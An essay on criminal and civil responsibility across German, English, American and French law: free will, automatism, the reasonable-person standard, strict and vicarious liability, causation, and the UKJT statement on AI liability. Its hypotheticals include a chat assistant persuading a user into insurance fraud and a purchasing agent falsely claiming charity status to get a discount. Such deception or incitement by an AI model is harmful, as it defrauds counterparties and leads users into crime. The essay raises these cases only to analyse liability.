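In *Willensfreiheit und rechtliche Schuld*, the criminal lawyer Merkel (2014) makes a similar argument from the rule that defendants get the benefit of the doubt. Courts must apply this rule to the factual conditions of guilt, and whether someone could have decided otherwise is at least partly a question of fact, since decisions depend on the brain. Some lawyers say that parliament has laid down that people are free. Merkel compares this to a law telling courts to treat defendants who might be mentally ill as sane. Such a law would be unconstitutional, and parliament needs a special justification for settling doubts about free will in the same way.

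The stroke example is less damaging than it looks. The doctors' estimate comes from an injury to one man's brain, whereas doubts about free will apply equally to everyone, and nobody has a sensible way to quantify them. People still blame liars when they have no particular reason to suspect a stroke, and this seems fair. But a defender of the doctrine cannot easily give this reply, because it implies that ordinary competence is enough for blame, without the further, unprovable freedom.

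### Freedom as the absence of excluding grounds

Willaschek himself thinks ordinary competence is enough. He borrows Hart's idea of a defeasible concept, which applies whenever certain starting conditions hold, unless there is an exception. In German law, for example, an act that fits the definition of an offence is unlawful unless there is a justification, and nobody thinks courts must also postulate a hidden property of unlawfulness. Willaschek proposes treating the capacity for guilt the same way, so that an adult has it unless a ground in section 20 applies.

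This claim about what the capacity is differs from the practical rule about when courts may assume it. Judges need not investigate further if nothing suggests a disorder. But a defendant whose disorder nobody noticed still lacks the capacity, and a court that convicts him has made a mistake.

In criminal law, then, free will consists of the two abilities in section 20: seeing that an act is wrong and acting on that insight. Willaschek accepts that offenders must have been able to act otherwise, but in an everyday sense of "able". Someone who has learned Italian and not forgotten it can speak Italian, even on an evening when she speaks only German. Likewise, an adult who has learned to recognise wrongdoing and hold back from it could have held back, even if determinism is true and it was already settled that he wouldn't.

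Merkel doubts that a general ability of this kind can justify punishing a particular act. He grants that a pianist who is swimming lengths still has the ability to play the piano. But if a man passes up every chance to rob people for forty years and then commits a robbery, his record shows only that he can generally obey the law, not that he could have done so on that day, when something must have been different. Merkel compares him to a brain surgeon who has performed many difficult operations but finds herself unable to operate on her own child.

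Most people would not blame the surgeon, although she has lost none of her skill. This suggests that a fair reproach depends on whether the person could use the ability in the circumstances. Willaschek can accept this if the circumstances include things like panic, but then a court has to decide which circumstances count, and the robber's mere desire for money should not.

Willaschek says that a healthy adult cannot lose either of the two abilities for a reason that is not on the list. The last category in section 20 is a catch-all, which courts have applied to conditions as different as alcoholism, personality disorders and gambling addiction, and he thinks that having both abilities is part of what mental health means for an adult. On this view, anyone who says that software took away their ability to resist must also say that it made them ill, at least for a time.

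### A reproach for the wrong alone

Claus Roxin, one of Germany's most influential criminal lawyers, tries to avoid relying on free will. He requires "normative addressability", meaning roughly that legal norms could reach the offender and influence the decision. But like the prevailing doctrine, he treats the freedom this involves as something the law lays down. Willaschek therefore thinks Roxin differs from his opponents in little more than wording.

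Roxin argues that the law may treat people as free in the same way that it treats them as equal, although in fact they differ. Hörnle answers that people usually benefit when the law treats them as equal, whereas offenders go to prison because the law treats them as free. A fiction needs better reasons when its consequences are heavier.

Hörnle's own solution is to keep punishment but give up the reproach of guilt, as the title of her book indicates. She thinks a court should tell a convicted offender that he wronged someone, without adding that he failed personally by deciding as he did. Suppose a man quarrels with another customer in a pub and deliberately hits him on the head with a heavy beer mug, causing months of suffering. The attacker may say that a terrible childhood shaped his character. Hörnle replies that he still wronged the victim, and that a court speaking on the victim's behalf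 needs to say no more. She takes this emphasis on what people owe one another from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who calls it the second-person standpoint.

Hörnle keeps addressability in her account, but as a condition for making the reproach at all, since it is pointless to reproach somebody who cannot understand it. She therefore thinks courts should check for childhood and serious disorder before they examine the offence. She treats this as a yes-or-no question and would abolish section 21 of the code, which allows a lighter sentence for people whose capacities were considerably reduced. She expects strong resistance to this, with good reason. If two men commit the same assault and one of them can barely control himself, many people will think that he deserves less punishment, and her theory cannot support that judgment.

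Hörnle does not want to replace punishment with treatment or detention based only on future danger. According to Hirsch, such a system would have to release a murderer who had since reformed completely, and could lock up a persistent petty thief for far longer than the thefts deserved.

Hörnle's theory abolishes guilt and rejects the idea that offenders must have been able to decide otherwise, but it still requires them to be able to understand norms and control their impulses.

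### Involuntary acts and insanity in the common law

American and English judges also talk about free will. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a scrap dealer who had taken spent bomb casings from an air force range, thinking the air force had abandoned them. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the idea that crime requires intention is as universal in mature legal systems as belief in "freedom of the human will". But Morissette won because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he meant to steal, and nobody had suggested that his will was less free than anyone else's.

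A more basic requirement is that the defendant performed a voluntary act, or failed to do something he was able to do. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their laws, does not count reflexes, convulsions or movements during sleep as voluntary. In England the corresponding defence is automatism. Claydon (2015), in *Reforming automatism and insanity*, quotes Lord Denning's standard definition, which covers acts done "by the muscles without any control by the mind" and acts done while unconscious, such as while sleepwalking.

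Brian Thomas, who killed his wife while he was asleep, succeeded with this defence. Sleep experts for both sides tested him and agreed that his mind had no control over his body during the killing. The prosecution dropped its attempt to have him found insane, and the jury found him not guilty.

Short of that, the defence is very hard to establish. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 1992, a lorry driver relied on a psychologist's evidence that he had been "driving without awareness", a trance-like state that long motorway journeys can bring on. The court held that the jury should not have considered automatism, because the defence requires "a total destruction of voluntary control" and the driver had kept some control of the lorry, though very little.

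If the cause of the automatism is internal, such as a disease, English law usually treats it as a form of insanity. The insanity defence, set out in the M'Naghten Rules of 1843, requires a disease of the mind that prevented the defendant from knowing what he was doing or from knowing that it was wrong. Unlike section 20 of the German code, it does not cover a defendant who knew his act was wrong but could not act on that knowledge.

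Claydon illustrates the gap with an American patient whose sexual behaviour changed as a tumour grew in the front of his brain. He collected child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. His behaviour returned to normal after surgeons removed the tumour. The urges returned when the tumour grew back and disappeared again after a second operation. His neurologists concluded that he could not stop himself, although he knew that his behaviour was unacceptable. Claydon thinks this knowledge would have left the man without a defence in England.

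The Law Commission for England and Wales has proposed a new defence for people who wholly lose the capacity to control their conduct because of a recognised medical condition. Claydon doubts that even this would have helped the patient, who had gone to great lengths to hide his behaviour and so seems to have kept some control. In Germany he could at least have argued that he was unable to act on what he knew and, if that failed, asked for a lighter sentence under section 21.

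### Rationality or a fair opportunity

Morse argues that criminal law is compatible with determinism and that none of its doctrines uses free will as a criterion. Courts ask whether the defendant acted, what he intended or knew, and whether he was capable of rational conduct. Children and people with severe psychosis escape punishment because they are not rational enough, not because their acts have more causes than other people's. On this view, Jackson's remark about the human will expresses a background belief that the law could drop without changing any rule.

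This account fits the insanity defence well, but it has more difficulty explaining the case of the tumour patient, because he understood his situation and took sensible steps to avoid discovery. Morse suspects that many apparent failures of control are failures of rationality, and he could say that the urge kept the patient from giving proper weight to the reasons against acting. But that stretches the meaning of "rationality" quite far, and a theory that makes control a separate requirement describes the case more naturally.

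Hart thought that just punishment requires a fair opportunity to obey the law as well as the capacity to do so. David Brink has developed this into a theory whose two main parts are normative competence, which is much the same as reasons-responsiveness, and situational control, which is freedom from undue interference by other people or by circumstances. Situational control helps to explain why duress can excuse. A bank clerk who opens the safe because a robber is pointing a gun at her child is rational, but she has no fair chance to do otherwise.

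For automated systems, the most useful version of the assumption may be that people are responsible only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Software rarely damages anyone's reasoning, but it can easily hide the relevant facts or leave too little time to consider them. A competent person may then have had no such opportunity.

### Crimes without guilt

Several parts of the criminal law seem to ignore the assumption. In *Pharmaceutical Society v Storkwain* (1986), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction of a pharmacy company that had supplied drugs on forged prescriptions. Nobody had shown that its staff were dishonest or careless. This is strict liability, which German law does not allow in criminal cases. Hörnle explains that the culpability principle requires at least a breach of duty.

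Some common-law offences punish people who could not reasonably have known that they were doing anything wrong. Supporters of strict liability can say that pharmacists choose their trade and know its risks, so they have had a fair opportunity to avoid conviction. But that choice does little to help a pharmacist who is handed a convincing forged prescription. Most of these strict-liability offences concern matters such as food, medicines or traffic and carry modest penalties. In *Morissette* the Supreme Court distinguished them from theft, for which it required a guilty mind.

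Even strict liability offences usually require a voluntary act. A driver can commit a speeding offence without noticing the speed limit, but not if a sudden fit has made him unconscious.

Corporate crime is a different kind of exception, since a company has no judgement apart from that of the people in it. American federal courts can convict a company for a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally looked for a guilty mind in someone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind, and in 2023 Parliament extended this to senior managers for many economic crimes. These rules attribute a person's guilt to the company. They do not fit the purchasing agent in case 3 very well, because when it lied to get a charity discount, no human intended to deceive anybody. Germany has traditionally not convicted companies of crimes,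 although it can fine them when their managers commit offences.

Courts punish people for crimes committed while voluntarily intoxicated, even though they may have had very little control when they acted. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), the House of Lords upheld the assault convictions of a man who said drink and drugs had left him unaware of what he was doing. The obvious justification is tracing, which bases his responsibility on his earlier choice to take them. But people who get drunk seldom foresee the particular crime they go on to commit, and the English rule does not require them to have foreseen it.

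German law deals with this more openly. If someone was too drunk to be capable of guilt, section 323a of the criminal code allows the court to punish him for getting drunk, with up to five years in prison. This places his guilt at a time when he could still govern himself. The solution is imperfect because he is punished only if he then commits an unlawful act, which he need not have foreseen.

In *R v Kingston* (1994), a more troubling case, the defendant said he had abused a boy because another man had secretly drugged him, and that he normally resisted such desires. Tracing cannot apply to someone who did not choose to take the drug. The House of Lords nevertheless restored his conviction because he had still intended the abuse. English law therefore sometimes requires less for guilt than most philosophical accounts require for responsibility, and it leaves differences in self-control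 to be considered at sentencing.

### Blaming the system in court

A defendant who blames an automated system will often find it simpler to argue that they lacked intention or knowledge than that they lacked self-determination. If Morissette had worked for the air force and its inventory software had wrongly listed the casings as scrap free for staff to take, he would not have been guilty of theft, because he would not have intended to steal. This defence is consistent with the assumption of self-determination, because he would still have governed himself, although using false information. The benefits officer in case 2 has a similar defence if she honestly believed the mistaken recommendation and the offence requires intention or knowledge.

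For offences that don't require these, she might say that she approved the recommendation automatically, as she had approved hundreds before it. In England the case of the lorry driver is a serious obstacle to this defence. He too was doing a familiar task with very little awareness, and the court held that he was driving. She would have to show that she had no control over her hand, or that the software entered the approval without her. How carefully she should have checked is a separate question, and prosecutions of people who supervise machines usually depend on it.

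The user in case 1, whom a chat assistant talked into insurance fraud, clearly acted voluntarily and knew that the theft had never happened. To challenge the assumption itself, this user would need evidence that a disorder removed the relevant capacity at the time of the claim. In England that means the capacity to know what they were doing or that it was wrong, while a German court would also consider whether they could act on that knowledge. Transcripts showing that the assistant was persistent and persuasive would not be enough. They might hurt the defence if the user had asked how to avoid getting caught, as the tumour patient's secrecy counted against him.

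The burden of proof also matters. In England, a defendant who pleads insanity must prove that they were more likely than not insane. A defendant who pleads automatism with an external cause only has to produce proper evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the automatism. German judges investigate the question themselves once there are signs of a disorder, and they must acquit if a real doubt remains about whether the defendant was capable of guilt. The same psychiatric report about a user could therefore lead to a conviction in London and an acquittal in Berlin.

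The existing defences offer little to someone whom a system leaves competent but without a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. English duress requires a threat of death or serious injury, and the German excuse of necessity requires a danger to life, limb or liberty. Neither would cover an official who approved something she knew was unlawful, because her employer dismissed anyone who overruled the software too often. She could still ask the court for a lighter sentence.

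## Civil fault and liability without personal self-governance

An official acquitted of a crime may still have to pay for the harm she caused. Civil courts decide who should bear a loss, and regularly hold people to a standard of care they may have been unable to meet.

### The reasonable person

In 1835 a Shropshire man named Menlove built a hay rick near the boundary of his land. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that the rick was dangerous. He had insured his stock, and he answered that "he would chance it". He did make a kind of chimney through the rick, which may have increased the danger. The hay caught fire, and the flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed his neighbour's cottages.

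The neighbour sued, and the judge told the jury that Menlove had to be as cautious as a prudent man would have been. Menlove lost and asked for a new trial. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), his lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, and that if he had, he should not have to pay for the misfortune of being less intelligent than other people. The court upheld the verdict. Chief Justice Tindal answered that individual judgement is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", so a test based on it would be no rule at all.

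Under this objective standard of care, a defendant is negligent if a reasonable person in the same position would have taken more care, whether or not the defendant was capable of taking it. Menlove is a poor example of an incapable defendant. One of the other judges thought that "he would chance it" plainly referred to the insurance, which suggests that he understood the risk and gambled on it.

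*Nettleship v Weston* (1971) is a better test of the rule. Mrs Weston, a learner driver, hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. She was doing her best, and no learner can drive like an experienced motorist, but the Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver. Lord Denning said she was not morally at fault but was legally liable "because she is insured and the risk should fall on her".

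The standard does take some things about a defendant into account. Courts compare children with ordinary children of their age, and surgeons with competent surgeons. They do not ask how good the individual defendant's judgement is in either case.

Tindal's reason for the rule was practical. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré later offered one based on fairness. He argued that people take the credit when their actions turn out well by luck, so they should also bear the losses when their actions turn out badly. Honoré thought this was fair only to people with enough general ability to gain more than they lose over time. A slow-witted farmer probably has that ability, but someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may not.

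### Defendants who lacked capacity

In *Dunnage v Randall*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2015, Vince Randall poured petrol over himself during an argument at his nephew's home. The nephew tried to stop him from lighting it, and both caught fire. Randall died. The nephew escaped by jumping from a balcony but was seriously burned. After Randall's death, doctors diagnosed him with florid paranoid schizophrenia, and 39 Essex Chambers' *Dunnage v Randall UK Insurance Ltd* describes delusions that had "dispossessed him of his own mind".

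Lady Justice Arden accepted that Randall had been unable to choose any course of action that would have avoided the danger. The court still found him negligent because his mind, though disordered, had directed his actions. The judges would excuse only a defendant whose condition removed responsibility entirely. The nephew's claim also depended on an insurance policy that excluded wilful or malicious acts. The court held that Randall had not acted wilfully or maliciously, because he had lost control over his choices, so the exclusion did not apply.

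An earlier decision by the same court, *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), is hard to reconcile with this. A lorry driver crashed into a shop during an attack of low blood sugar, caused by a condition he did not know he had. The court excused him, even though he may not have lost consciousness completely. It said the criminal test of automatism, which requires a total loss of control, does not apply in civil cases.

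Pullar (2019) argues that the two decisions are inconsistent. Neither man was capable of rational control when he caused the harm, and the judges in *Dunnage* denied that it matters whether an incapacity is physical or mental. Pullar adds that the law holds children to a lower standard because they can't fully appreciate risks or control their impulses, and that the same is true of some adults with severe mental illness. Pullar therefore wants Parliament to let judges exclude certain mentally ill defendants from liability.

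The comparison with the lorry driver is convincing, but the one with children is weaker. A court can ask what an ordinary ten-year-old would have done without examining that particular child's mind, but there is no equally familiar standard for an ordinary person with delusions.

American law openly distinguishes between body and mind. Section 11 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, excuses people suddenly incapacitated by physical illness, unless they could reasonably have foreseen the incapacity. It judges a person with a physical disability against a careful person with the same disability. But an adult's mental or emotional disability makes no difference to whether the adult was negligent.

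Some American courts have been less strict. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance Co.* (1970), a driver believed that God had taken hold of her steering wheel, and she accelerated because she thought her car could fly. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said it would excuse someone struck by such a delusion without warning, but it upheld the verdict against her insurer because the jury could find that she had had warnings. The court also listed the usual reasons for holding mentally ill people liable, none of which implies that the defendant could have behaved better. If one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one who caused it. Liability also encourages relatives to look after the person, and it removes any incentive to fake insanity.

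France goes further. Article 414-3 of its Civil Code requires people who cause harm while suffering from a mental disorder to pay compensation. French courts have also held very young children liable. In a 1984 case, a three-year-old fell from a makeshift swing while holding a stick, and the stick put out his friend's eye. France's highest civil court held him liable as the person in control of the stick, and said the lower court did not have to consider whether he could understand what he was doing.

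Under section 827 of the German Civil Code, by contrast, people are not responsible for harm they cause while unconscious or while a mental disorder prevents them from freely determining their will. People who put themselves in such a state with drink or drugs are liable as if they had been negligent, unless they got into it through no fault of their own. Children under seven are never responsible. German courts hold everyone else to an objective standard of care, so liability depends on whether a person could govern themselves at all, but not on how well.

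Section 829 then limits the exemption. If the victim cannot recover from someone who should have been supervising the exempt person, a court can still order the exempt person to pay as much as fairness requires, given both sides' finances. The court must leave the exempt person enough to live on. A wealthy man with severe psychosis might therefore have to compensate a poor neighbour whose house he burned down, even though he was not responsible for the fire under the code.

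German civil law thus makes a version of the same assumption about self-governance as German criminal law. France and England impose civil liability largely without that assumption, so civil liability does not by its nature require self-governance.

### Strict and vicarious liability

Strict liability, unlike negligence, does not depend on comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water broke through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. A claimant today must show that the defendant accumulated something exceptionally dangerous in the course of an unusual use of land, and that it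 escaped. The kind of damage must also have been reasonably foreseeable. If these conditions are met, proof that the defendant took every precaution is not a defence.

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another person committed. The claimant must show that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, or in a similar relationship with the defendant, and that the wrong was closely connected with the work. In *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), a petrol station attendant attacked a customer who had asked him to print some documents. The supermarket was liable even though a supervisor had told him to stop. In 2020, however, the Supreme Court held that the same company was not liable when an employee published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

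An employer can therefore be liable without having done anything wrong, but only if an employee has. The shop owners in *Mansfield* sued Weetabix as the driver's employer, and they lost because the driver was not negligent.

Civil law can make a person pay for harm without assuming that the person governs themselves, but it needs a legal person to whom it can attach the harm, which can be a company or a dead person's estate. If a wild fox kills your hens, you bear the loss, but if a wolf escapes from a zoo and kills them, its keeper has to pay, however good the fence was. The wolf understands no more about property than the fox does, so the difference is that the wolf has a keeper. The link to a legal person may be something that person did, such as stacking hay, a position that carries duties, such as running a hospital, or an enterprise that the person runs, as with the supermarket.

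### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on harm from AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of lawyers backed by the British government, applied these doctrines to AI in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published on 7 July 2026. The 130-page statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. It does not bind the courts, but they have widely cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

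The UKJT defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", in the sense of machine autonomy. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the features that the taskforce thinks cause legal difficulty: the relationship between inputs and outputs is unpredictable, the system's reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over its output.

The January draft explained why these features make people uncertain about the law. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) summarises that explanation, English private law has traditionally traced liability to a person's own voluntary actions or to those of a human acting for them. It had "never previously needed to address the capability of autonomy" in anything except humans.

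The taskforce nevertheless thinks existing law is adequate. AI has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages, and a claimant has to find a person or company to sue. Where there is a contract, its terms will usually determine who pays. Otherwise the claim will normally be in negligence, and the taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why its principles should not apply.

A radiologist owes patients a duty of care whether she reads their scans with or without software. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the software's developer may also owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe one, because such a model has so many uses that any particular harm may be hard to foresee.

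Courts would then ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, for instance in choosing and testing the system or in deciding to use AI at all. These are human decisions, so courts can still judge them by the standard of a reasonable person. But Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, points out that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would go wrong.

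Nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because vicarious liability requires that another legal person committed a wrong. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, so a bank may have to pay if a clerk pastes a customer's medical records into a public chatbot. But if the bank's own chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, the customer must show that the bank or someone working for it was at fault, or find another basis for the claim.

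One such basis is a non-delegable duty. Someone who owes this kind of duty can leave others to perform it but remains liable for it. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, for example, and hospitals owe their patients safe treatment. Suppose an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals in England, uses a company's diagnostic tool and a fault in the tool injures a patient. The taskforce thinks the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

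This is the closest the statement comes to replacing vicarious liability for machines, but it may not cover every case. The leading decision, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a schoolgirl who suffered brain damage in a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty was non-delegable, and one of its conditions was that the contractor had been negligent in doing the job. The hospital case looks similar if the developer built the diagnostic tool carelessly, but if the tool failed although everyone had been careful, it is much less clear that *Woodland* supports the patient's claim.

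The statement sets a stricter standard for professionals. A lawyer or doctor who uses AI must understand it well enough, check that it suits the task and review what it produces. Telling clients about the software does not excuse using it badly. English courts usually judge doctors by the *Bolam* test, which asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did and whether that opinion stands up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that this test will remain central even where the software is more accurate than the doctor.

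Professionals may also be negligent if they don't use AI when a competent colleague would have. The taskforce's examples include a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available system could have detected, and a solicitor who fails to suggest an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents. A&O Shearman objects that professionals should normally use their own judgement to choose between suitable tools. That seems right while competent professionals disagree about a tool. Once nearly all of them rely on it, a radiologist who sincerely distrusts the software is in much the same position as Menlove, and having followed her own best judgement will not help her.

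Some civil wrongs depend on what a person actually knew or intended. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that a developer or user commits deceit through a chatbot only if they intended someone to believe its statement and either intended the statement to be false or were reckless about whether it was true. The firm in case 3, whose purchasing agent falsely told a supplier that the firm was a charity, would therefore not be liable for deceit if nobody at the firm expected the agent to make such a false statement. The supplier would have a better chance with a claim for negligent misstatement, because the firm had presented the agent as acting on its behalf.

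### Harm that nobody caused carelessly

Some respondents to the UKJT's consultation worried about "liability gaps". The Law Gazette reports that one such gap arises when AI causes harm even though it was reasonable to deploy it. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, replied that "in the real world there's a user" who decided to deploy the system. He said that in most real examples the harm comes from a decision to use AI or not to use it.

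Lavy's reply identifies a person to sue, but that person may not have been negligent. Even according to the statement, without fault the risk of harm generally "lies where it falls", meaning that the victim bears it. English law imposes strict liability for defective products, but this currently generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A homeowner injured by a defective robot lawnmower may therefore have a claim without proving fault, while someone who relied on equally defective software from a website may not.

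The consultation also raised the problem of proving that an opaque system caused the harm. Lavy called this gap more theoretical than real, because courts have dealt with similar problems before. They can view a claimant's evidence more favourably if the defendant failed to keep proper records, and experts can rerun a system with different inputs to see what would have changed. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers later developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Scientific evidence could not establish which exposure was to blame, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. However, those employers had all broken their duties, so the decision helps only claimants who can prove fault but not causation.

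The UKJT is right to be confident that English courts can decide these cases, but the courts will sometimes decide that the victim gets nothing, as happened to the shop owners in *Mansfield*, a case that involved no AI. Whether that is acceptable is a separate question, and Lavy says the taskforce deliberately avoided expressing an opinion on what the law should be. The answer may depend largely on how often such cases arise. A driver with an undiagnosed illness is a rare misfortune, but a flaw in widely used software can harm thousands of people even when everyone involved was reasonably careful. The taskforce also acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law of negligence develops further.

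### The benefits officer's mistake

If the claimant in case 2 sues over the lost payment, the benefits officer's state of mind matters less than it would in a criminal court. Being tired or having come to trust the software is no defence if a reasonable officer would have noticed the mistake. If the screen gave her nothing to check and a reasonable officer would also have approved the recommendation, she was not negligent. Her employer could not then be vicariously liable for her approval, though it might itself have been negligent in buying the system or instructing staff how to use it.

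In England, however, the claim would probably fail before a court reached any of this. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, reported in 1989, the Court of Appeal held that an official deciding a claim for unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care. The proper remedy was to appeal against the decision. A successful appeal gets the claimant the missing money without proof that the officer, her employer or the developer was careless, because the state owes the payment if the claimant meets the conditions for it.

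If the officer had worked in a hospital and had wrongly stopped a patient's medicine on the software's advice, the patient could have sued for the resulting injury. The hospital would have been vicariously liable for any negligence on her part, and perhaps liable under its own non-delegable duty if she had not been negligent. The benefits claimant has no such claim. If he was evicted while waiting for his appeal, the back payment would not compensate him for losing his home.

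## Free choice as a break in causation

A defendant's liability can also depend on whether somebody else governed themselves. To hold a defendant liable for harm, a court usually has to find that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. That test excludes very little. Even a burglar's parents meet it, since the burglary would not have happened if they had not had the child. Courts therefore also ask whether a later event stops the defendant's conduct from counting in law as the cause. A free choice by the victim or a third party often does, and lawyers then call it an intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*.

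### Hart and Honoré's principle

Judges often say that they decide such questions by common sense. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) quotes the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, who calls these appeals "an empty slogan". Hart and Tony Honoré took them more seriously. In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, they tried to work out how people ordinarily pick out one cause from all the conditions needed for an event. They concluded that people look for something abnormal or for a deliberate human act. A house fire needs oxygen, but people blame the short circuit or the dropped cigarette. If a fire broke out in a laboratory that takes care to exclude oxygen, they might well blame the oxygen.

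In this account, an earlier event stops counting as the cause after "the free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" who means to exploit the situation. Suppose a gardener carelessly leaves a bonfire smouldering. If an ordinary breeze carries a spark to the neighbour's shed, the gardener has caused the fire, but if a passer-by sets light to the shed with a burning branch, the passer-by has caused it. This holds even where arson is common, because a choice does not have to be surprising to break the causal chain.

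Hart and Honoré's main argument was that people judge causes this way outside court, and Summers adds that psychological experiments support them. But even if most people reason this way, it doesn't follow that courts should. In the preface to the second edition (1985), Hart and Honoré also offered a moral reason. People come to see themselves as separate individuals, and to respect themselves, largely by reflecting on what their own actions bring about without anyone else's intervention. If what the gardener did included whatever other people chose to do with his bonfire, it would be much harder to tell his effects on the world from theirs.

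### *R v Kennedy (No 2)*

In September 1996 a man named Kennedy visited Marco Bosque, who wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died soon afterwards. A jury convicted Kennedy of supplying the drug and of manslaughter.

In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed a manslaughter conviction. Lord Bingham wrote in paragraph 14 that criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as "autonomous beings able to make their own decisions". One person therefore does not cause another's act if the other made a voluntary and informed decision to do it. He quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who said that urging someone to do something may make them far more likely to do it, but does not cause it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water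 to boil.

The prosecution's remaining argument was that Kennedy had administered the heroin, which would have been a crime in itself. The court answered that Bosque had a choice whether to inject himself and knew what he was doing. It also overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a user's arm during the injection, reasoning that the user had still acted freely.

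In paragraph 17 the court used Williams's work to explain why the law has separate rules for accomplices. Someone who encourages a burglary does not, on this view, cause it, so the law holds him responsible by making him a party to the burglar's crime. These rules did not help the prosecution, because Bosque had committed no crime by injecting himself. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, warns that the result could differ in countries where using the drug is an offence.

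These rules leave a gap in Case 1, in which a chat assistant talks a user into insurance fraud. A friend who did the same would be an accomplice to the fraud, though not its cause. The assistant cannot be an accomplice because it has no legal personality. Its developer probably did not know about the conversation or intend to encourage a crime. Unless an exception covers the user, the law will treat the fraud as the user's alone.

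Paragraph 14 does list exceptions. They cover young or vulnerable people, anyone else who is less than fully responsible for what they do, and cases of duress, necessity, deception or mistake. Nobody argued that any of them applied to Bosque. Civil courts reason in a similar way, so the exception for mistake could matter in case 2. The benefits officer's approval comes between the developer's faulty software and the claimant's loss, but it is not an informed choice if she believes the recommendation. If she notices the error and approves the recommendation anyway, the developer has a much better argument that she caused the loss.

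### How much freedom the principle requires

Antje du Bois-Pedain, in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), finds it odd that the court chose a heroin user as its model of free and informed choice, when philosophers use addicts as standard examples of people who are not free. The decision makes more sense if "free" means that Kennedy put no pressure on Bosque. But that is a much weaker condition than self-governance, and a court that accepts it has not examined how the victim made his choice.

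Other decisions are hard to explain on either reading. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a woman whom the defendant had stabbed refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died. Her refusal was deliberate, informed and unforced, yet the court held that he had caused her death. In another English case, police officers shooting at a gunman killed the girl he was using as a shield. The criminal courts held the gunman responsible for her death, although the officers' conduct was voluntary enough for the police to be liable in negligence. One possible explanation is that both defendants had put someone in a position where they had to react, whereas Bosque could have said no.

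Du Bois-Pedain prefers an approach that the philosopher Joel Feinberg developed in response to Hart and Honoré. Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in causing another person's voluntary act. He focused on how much of the explanation lies with each person. If a trivial remark is enough to provoke someone, that person's own character mostly explains the act, but if it takes an enormous shock, the act belongs partly to whoever delivered the shock. A person who knowingly exploits someone else's weakness remains responsible however little it took.

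Feinberg's approach makes better sense of *R v Field* (2021). Field knew that he stood to inherit from an older man, and had secretly drugged him for months to make him doubt his sanity. One evening he encouraged the man to drink a lot of whisky, which killed him in combination with a sedative. The trial judge told the jury that the man's decision to drink was not informed unless he knew that Field meant the whisky to kill him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. As du Bois-Pedain objects, the man knew what he was drinking. It is more convincing to say that Field's long campaign explains why the man drank it. But Feinberg's approach treats influence as a matter of degree, so neither a defendant nor a jury can be sure in advance how much is too much.

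### Suicide

Courts traditionally held that suicide breaks the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court refused his executors compensation because the proximate cause of death was "his own act of self-destruction". It did not ask whether he had acted freely. The traditional rule was therefore harsher than Hart and Honoré's principle could justify.

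Later courts made exceptions, including one for impaired capacity. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a machine struck a factory worker on the head and disfigured him. He became severely depressed and killed himself almost six years later. Months after *Kennedy*, Lord Bingham held that the suicide was not the voluntary, informed decision of an adult of sound mind, because the depression caused by the employer had impaired the man's judgement. His widow won her claim.

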